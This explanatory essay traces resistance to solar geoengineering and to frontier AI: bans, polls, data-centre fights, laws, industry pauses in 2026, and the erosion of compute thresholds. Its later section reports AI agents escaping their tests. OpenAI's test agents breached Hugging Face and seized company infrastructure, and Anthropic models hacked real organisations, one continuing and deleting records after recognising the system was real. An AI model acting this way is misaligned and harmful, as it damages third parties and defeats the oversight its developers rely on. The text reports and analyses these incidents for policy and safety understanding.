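In January 2023 the Mexican government said it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, complaining that the company Make Sunsets had acted without notice or consent. Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada the next month. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of its flights.

In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances to change the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025, and Florida made violations a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Much of the support came from people who believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that aircraft secretly spray the population with chemicals. Green groups had made nearly the same demand for entirely different reasons.

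A state can stop an experiment like the one in Alameda, but it cannot keep out particles that others release into the stratosphere. Winds there carry them around the world, so Tennessee would get much the same haze whether someone released them over Nashville or over the Pacific. State bans mainly restrict small local research, which does the least harm.

Confusion about solar geoengineering has become a problem for people who want rules to govern it. A primer from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) devotes a section to distinguishing it from chemtrails and ordinary weather modification. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25 per cent above their level when Crutzen wrote his essay. He told BioEd Online in 2006 that the idea would need twenty years of intensive international research before anyone could use it. Twenty years later, scientists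 have done a great deal of modelling but very few of the outdoor tests he had in mind.

### Does research invite deployment?

Opponents argue that research creates its own momentum, because the specialists it trains, the investors it attracts and the equipment it produces all create pressure to continue. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, whom Stilgoe and colleagues cite, warned that research often leads to development without anyone deciding that it should. Opponents also expect governments to relax about emissions once a remedy seems available, well before it works. They add that a technology that changes the world's climate would need the consent of people everywhere, which no existing institution could obtain.

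Supporters reply that refusing to do research won't prevent deployment. Watson said some of his colleagues believe that aircraft able to carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere already exist, so a government could start tomorrow while knowing very little about the side effects. Hunt, his colleague at Cambridge, compared the technology to chemotherapy, a poison that people accept when they are sick enough. Korzekwa adds that the objection to experiments is partly circular, because opponents cite a lack of safety evidence that they helped cause by blocking experiments.

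Much of the dispute depends on how much research raises the chance of a reckless deployment and how much it reduces the damage from one, and nobody knows either quantity. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of deploying the particles recklessly, and research raises this to 15 per cent by making the idea respectable. The research still reduces the expected harm if it makes a deployment more than a third less damaging. The opponents are right if research only shows engineers how to build a better hose for releasing the particles, but it might prevent a catastrophe if it reveals that a particular particle destroys ozone.

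Small experiments can show how particles clump together or react with ozone, but not how a permanent haze would affect the monsoon. Only models can address that in advance, and a full deployment would itself be an experiment. This weakens the supporters' promise of an informed decision, though better measurements of the particles would also improve the models.

In 2013, the researchers Edward Parson and David Keith proposed a compromise in which governments would ban any experiment large enough to affect the climate noticeably but allow very small ones. Stilgoe and colleagues doubt that the public would accept such a threshold, because the Norfolk test caused an uproar even though it would have fallen far below it. They prefer continuing discussion between scientists and the public about what the research is for.

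Neither approach does much about a privately funded company that doesn't want to discuss its purpose. The members of SPICE had agreed to publish all their results, but a company may keep its results secret. Supporters take this as a reason to let universities resume outdoor experiments. Opponents can answer that it is a better reason to pass laws that bind companies, though no international treaty does so yet.

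## Resistance to AI since 2023

Companies took up outdoor work in solar geoengineering after universities had given it up, whereas companies were already doing the most advanced work in AI when people began asking them to slow down, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. These AI companies have investors and paying customers, and governments treat their products as a source of national power. The temptation to continue is therefore much stronger than it was for a balloon experiment with mineral dust.

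### Three predictions

Katja Grace, who had earlier studied the Asilomar meeting, published an essay for AI Impacts three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Some people who feared that somebody would build a machine able to seize control of the world were trying to build a safer one first. Grace asked them to consider preventing such machines altogether, at least while nobody could tell how dangerous they would be. She also noticed that her colleagues met enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but took political difficulties as a reason not to try.

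A common objection was that AI is an arms race, in which each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other side does. Grace replied that this stops being true if the weapon may well destroy its owner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful system is worth 10, doing without one is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If rivals hold back, building is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 per cent. Holding back looks less attractive if a rival will build the system anyway, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the danger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what rivals believe, and persuasion can sometimes change those beliefs.

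In May 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a moral backlash strong enough to make human-level AI less likely by 2043. He expected job losses, AI-generated pornography and killings with hacked machines to provoke it. He thought disgust with AI researchers would then spread to anyone who dealt with them, including investors, chip suppliers, lawyers and landlords. In his view, the backlash could slow AI more than a formal moratorium, and treaties would be impossible without it. He pointed out that governments banned chemical weapons after the public had come to see mustard gas as an outrage.

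Jeffrey Heninger, also writing for AI Impacts, argued that AI could stall as nuclear power did, without the worldwide police state that some people thought a long halt would require. In most industries, he wrote, innovation happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation crushes such a cluster, it seldom re-forms in another country. AI research is easier to do remotely than most, and anyone can copy a finished system because it is software. But the most advanced systems need large numbers of chips, which only a few companies can make, and American prosecutors already pursue people who move abroad to escape American law. Heninger's precedents mostly lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a permanent halt.

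### Polls, protests and data centres

Public worry about AI jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in June 2025. AI improved enormously between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, but by this measure resistance to it did not grow. However, the 2025 survey was taken before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

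In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans also wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But answering a poll takes little effort, and very few people have done more. When PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands, demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, about 60 people came. That September a handful of activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of DeepMind and Anthropic, another leading AI company. Harrison's study of GM crops found that small protests can succeed, but those campaigners could put pressure on supermarkets, and the AI protesters had no equivalent in the supply chain.

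Opponents of data centres have found a better chokepoint, because a data centre needs land, electricity and usually the consent of a local council. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted 16 American projects worth $64 billion that developers had cancelled or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months it counted 20 more, worth $98 billion. These totals probably overstate the effect, because they include delays as well as cancellations and developers often propose more sites than they intend to build. Even so, no other form of public resistance to AI has affected so much investment.

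In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water it would use. The developer continued with the project on the same site, which lay outside the city, but responded to the opposition by redesigning the centre to cool its machines mainly with air.

Delay also hurts a data centre less than it hurt a nuclear plant. A utility could not move a half-finished reactor, whereas a company that loses a site can install its chips elsewhere. The chips are a large part of the cost and lose value quickly, so a long delay would be expensive once they were in place, but a company that loses its permit before they arrive avoids most of that expense.

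People who live near data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, noise, water use and the loss of farmland. A company could address all these objections and still train a dangerous model. Local campaigns might slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but the shortage would affect hospital records systems as well as risky training runs.

### Laws and regulators

California nearly enacted a law that required containment. Under SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to train would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down completely. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether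 anyone used them for risky purposes.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws make it easier for outsiders to learn about a danger, but they don't yet resemble the rules that stalled nuclear power, because neither requires a company to get a licence before training a model.

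The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as systems that sort job applicants, in response to complaints from businesses and several governments that the original timetable was too hard to meet. Companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, depending on the product.

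In Washington the two sides have fought over who may make rules for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. President Trump, who wanted a single, light national standard, ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge state laws in court. His administration has also taken some steps to address the danger. According to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the White House was planning in August 2026 to vet the most advanced models before companies released them widely. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

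Yet Trump said the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are building. If Congress acts, the main question for the states will be whether a federal law replaces their rules or adds to them.

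### Appeals from people in the field

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who set up his own AI company, xAI, that month. No leading developer announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter.

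Signatories of the institute's next major appeal, in October 2025, wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The biologists had requested much less in their 1974 letter, which was partly why it succeeded. More than 100,000 people eventually signed the 2025 appeal, including Nobel laureates and Prince Harry, but it was open to anyone, and most signatories, unlike the biologists, had no relevant research of their own to pause.

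In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 AI industry employees made a more modest request in an appeal known as Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Unlike most signatories of the earlier letters, these employees could slow the work by leaving.

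Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined them on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. Progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The attack by OpenAI's agents that July had also convinced him that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

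Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, since researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable for research on the models themselves but weaker for laws and inspections, which take years to set up and which governments could have begun to prepare in 2023.

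He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the later ones depend on others. Agreements between competitors to slow down may also break competition law unless governments help.

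Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported admitting evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump dismissed the need for guardrails. The agreement had some value because the leaders who agreed run competing companies, but the absence of Meta and the American government left large gaps.

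Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for a law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the law would require companies to assess risks when they start training a model as well as when they release it, accept government-approved testing and admit independent evaluators. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Officials could block the training or use of any model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

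On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that competition is useful but that people must keep control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety improves, and that OpenAI would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

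(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. Companies would have to use the same text and count words in the same way for their figures to be comparable. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous it is, so a regulator that used it to set a limit would still need other tests to find out what a model might do.

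### What the companies paused in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work, which no leading developer had done when the 2023 letter asked for it. Most of the halts affected either pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, or the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for completing tasks.

| Company | Date | Work that stopped | Length |
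|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Outside tests of hacking ability and riskier reinforcement-learning exercises | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

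OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the first slowdown to the July attack and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run but continued smaller runs and evaluations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Siegler compared the mood that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But no rule or agreement required the companies to slow down. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

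OpenAI's second halt was broader but shorter. It began after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and it lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training had already been running again for three weeks when the public learned on 23 October that the halt was over (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, while GPT-6 Astra remained available. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

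Anthropic, which in February had dropped an earlier pledge to pause, says no incident prompted its delay in November. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and to control its behaviour better. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News adds that small-scale research continues and that the company may extend the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, which could slow its progress for longer than the delay does.

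Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more critical. It objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic reported one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay. Index funds had to buy them that day for other reasons, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, but investors clearly did not rush to sell.

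Investors have so far kept funding AI. This is a problem for Miller's forecast, which relied on them coming to see AI as shameful, though his deadline is still 17 years away.

Lasting safety requirements may slow AI companies more than the pauses do. The Straits Times reported in August that OpenAI's planned system for watching its models' reasoning would need 20 per cent more computing power. If all of a company's work needed that much more and the company could not get more chips, it would do about a sixth less work over a year. A two-week halt would lose less than 4 per cent of a year's work. The extra computing power is probably needed for only some of the work, so the actual slowdown would be smaller than a sixth.

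### Who caused the pauses

It isn't clear how much of this restraint is back-pressure. A company that stops because its own software has attacked somebody may only be protecting itself. OpenAI's first two-week halt came soon after the July attack, and the company would have had reason to secure its systems even without protests. The accident is the simplest explanation for both halts.

Employees are the most likely source of outside pressure on Anthropic's leaders, if one counts them as members of their profession first. Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their preferences can influence a company more than a demonstration outside its office.

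In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, companies that copy that standard will become somewhat safer, while Anthropic's progress pushes them to move faster. Amodei admits that a leading company can influence others more but also speeds up the whole field.

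Competition is part of the explanation too. OpenAI says it paid a "real competitive cost" for its September halt, and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. PYMNTS covered the announcement of OpenAI's August slowdown under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A company in that position has a reason to ask for laws that bind everyone. It may sincerely fear the technology and also want to stop competitors from profiting while it waits.

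### Whether AI slowed down

Letters, laws, protests and lost data-centre sites had not visibly slowed the improvement of the best AI systems by September 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

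The steady trend does not show whether resistance slowed AI progress. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei believes, an industry that met no opposition might have gained 20 points instead of 16. Resistance could therefore have caused a real delay even though the trend held steady. It could also have had no effect, with growing investment keeping progress at its usual rate.

The company pauses are also too recent and too short to show up in the index. OpenAI had already found worrying abilities in Astra by early August, so much of the work behind its score came before the pauses. At 16 points a year, the index rises about 0.6 points in two weeks and about 1.8 in six. Differences that small are hard to detect, because Epoch's score for one older model has differed by 0.4 points between editions of its tables, and new models often raise the record by several points at once.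 The index also follows the best model from any company, so the record may rise on schedule if one developer waits while another continues.

China is a poor control group for the United States because its AI companies learn a great deal from American ones, so an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have proved to work and pick up ideas from published research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about 6 to 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely.

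It also makes displacement less likely than critics of a slowdown suppose. If American companies kept new models private for six more months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on American companies' computing power would reduce their lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably not eliminate it. That estimate depends on Chinese companies remaining short of chips and American companies keeping their secrets. A long American halt would also give Chinese companies time to do more of the original work themselves.

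### Fast invention and slow adoption

The capability index measures what models can do in tests, which may be a poor guide to their effect on society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new methods from developing products and from adoption, which happens only as fast as people and institutions change their habits. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to reorganise both their buildings and their work to suit it. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

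In their view, resistance has many more chances to work than the debate about pauses suggests, because every hospital, bank and court must decide whether to use a system. In 2023, for example, Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that lets them refuse to use AI and prevents studios from crediting it as a writer. The strike changed how their industry could use AI, though it did not slow the invention of better models.

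Slow adoption protects much less against a model that is dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents were still in an internal test. Slow adoption also protects less when a developer uses its newest model to build the next one, since the developer doesn't need any customer's consent. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies also need experience from the outside world to make AI useful, which limits how far they can get on their own. That is plausible for products such as medical software, but less so for programming, where a company can test much of the work on its own computers.

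Anthropic has begun to slow this internal kind of adoption. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. If a company finished such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12 per cent of the interval, and the 90-day wait that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider would take up about three-quarters. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so their work would slow by less than these proportions.

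## AI containment plans and the assumptions that failed

A law or a pause makes AI safer only if the beliefs behind it are true. Plans to contain AI have relied on four beliefs: a dangerous model needs an enormous and visible amount of computing power, a model being tested stays inside the test environment, a developer will stop when its safeguards fall short, and safeguards trained into a model survive after the developer publishes the model. By the end of 2026, events had weakened all four.

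### Computing power as a chokepoint

Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a data centre that holds that many is hard to hide. Officials can't easily judge how dangerous a model will be before it exists, but they can ask how much computing power its developer plans to use.

A compute threshold places legal duties on anyone who trains a model using more than a set number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such a threshold is practical because only a few companies can attempt runs of this size, and only once or twice a year,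 so the rules affect almost no one else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more guarded because most risks grow gradually rather than jumping at a fixed point. It treats thresholds as a compromise between what officials want to regulate and what they can measure.

Export controls use the same chokepoint against other countries. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, in an effort to keep Chinese developers well behind.

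On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. A week later the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI the day R1 was released, though California later put the order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations into SB 53.

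Training V3 took about a third of the computing power set by the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the American one. The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and uses 37 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to process each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

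DeepSeek's result departed less from earlier progress than investors thought. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 came out 21 months later and did at least as well on most tests with about a sixth of that compute, so the compute needed fell by a factor of just under 3 per year. Planners who had followed the trend could have expected somebody to do this around then. It was more surprising that a Chinese company did it under export controls.

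### How fast a threshold goes out of date

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year, as developers find better methods. If it falls f times a year, the number of years it takes to fall k times is

log k ÷ log f

| Yearly fall | Years for a tenfold fall | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
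| 3 times | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Even the slowest of these rates is a problem for a law that takes two years to pass. That rate roughly matches an older example in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of the drop.

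Treaty designers disagree about how much computing power to allow for training an AI model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a limit above which training would be illegal. These limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that just exceeds the loosest limit today would comply with the strictest in 6.3 years.

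The strictest proposal would also regulate clusters of about 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so today a hidden cluster of that size is nearly useless for breaking the ban. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same chips could train an equally capable model in six months. *The Closing Window* argues that if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through computing power would probably be impossible.

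*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used in the biggest training runs has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many that are no longer remarkable. Companies will then ask officials to raise the threshold, just when better methods are a reason to lower it. The paper adds that no government can independently check the figures developers report. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacked independent verification.

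A model can also perform better without more training if it uses more computing power to work out an answer, which is how o1 and R1 gained much of their ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing thresholds imposes any duty on this kind of use. It proposes keeping the thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, which seems about right.

### How far behind the open models are

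DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures how long a new ability stays with the few companies that regulators watch. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open models were about a year behind, and in October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk by that much. R1 came four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

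Better efficiency alone cannot explain such a short lag. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer three months behind the leader still needs about three-quarters of the leader's computing power. The companies behind the best open models must therefore own large clusters, learn from the leaders as Chinese companies do, or both. Export controls can limit the clusters but do little to stop companies from learning from the leaders.

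Supporters of export controls can reply that DeepSeek's result hardly tested the controls. The company trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which Washington did not ban until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so a country can keep its lead even as everyone's costs fall. But keeping a lead over China is a different goal from keeping a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, and the controls protect that lead only as long as Washington wants them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip than the H800, to China.

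Supporters of thresholds point out that regulators can revise them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

A more ambitious reply is that limits on computing power would slow the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found only modest support for this. About half of the innovations it catalogued would still have been possible for researchers limited to eight H100 chips. A limit that strict would have delayed or prevented the other half, but no government is close to imposing one.

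### Models that left their tests

Before releasing a model, developers test its hacking ability in a closed environment so that they don't first learn about it from a victim. The plan assumes that whatever the model does will stay in that environment.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It announced on 21 July that its models were behind the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but The Record's *OpenAI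 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicts arguments about liability.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own technical report, describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on. It adds that the agents reached other outside systems too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's account of the weeks before.

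The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In more than 141,000 test runs, it found three cases in which its models had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September. All four happened in tests that were connected to the internet by mistake.

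| Anthropic model | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It entered a third party's system and read a user's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | It took user data from a real business and deleted records, continuing after it had identified the system as real |
| Internal research model | It compromised unrelated accounts, then stopped once it had concluded that the target was real |
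| Mythos 5 | Its malicious software reached 15 real systems within an hour |

*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three organisations had not noticed anything. The earliest of those cases dated from April, so Anthropic had also gone about three months without noticing.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that does another 141,000 runs has a 95 per cent chance of at least one more case. The rate was also higher among the runs that could reach the internet. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. It also counts five escapes that companies disclosed in July and August: one at OpenAI, three at Anthropic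 and one at Meta. It lists none at Google, but the count depends on companies looking for such cases and reporting them.

Other totals have the same limitation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, just above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The Hugging Face story had made journalists and users more alert by then, which could explain such a small rise.

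Defenders of closed testing can argue that it worked, if clumsily, because the developers learned what their models could do before selling them and the known damage was limited. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. That is some comfort to customers, but developers often test models without those safeguards to see their full ability, so the most dangerous version of a model may be the one being tested. Developers still need to run such tests, but they now have to treat them as hazardous, as biologists do experiments with live viruses.

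### The pledge to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on them.

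The policy relied partly on back-pressure. Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping that by the time its models reached the most dangerous levels, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help impose safeguards that no company could manage alone. By February 2026 it had concluded that government engagement was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it was about to drop a burdensome promise, but its conclusion contradicts the optimists' belief that resistance will grow on its own as the danger grows.

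Anthropic also found that it could not tell when a model had crossed one of its risk thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. This kind of uncertainty will make it harder for a company to persuade a government to act.

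On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have such a model have strong safety measures, and it needs time to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

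Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same abilities. In 2023 this exception applied only to an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in the next version. They also think the old system discouraged honesty, because a company that admits its model has crossed a capability threshold must pay for expensive safeguards or stop.

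Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think an open retreat was better than a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably risky model. Such a release would have caused a scandal under the old pledge, whereas a report admitting that the risk is too high will not. Many outsiders were harsher. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some decided that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

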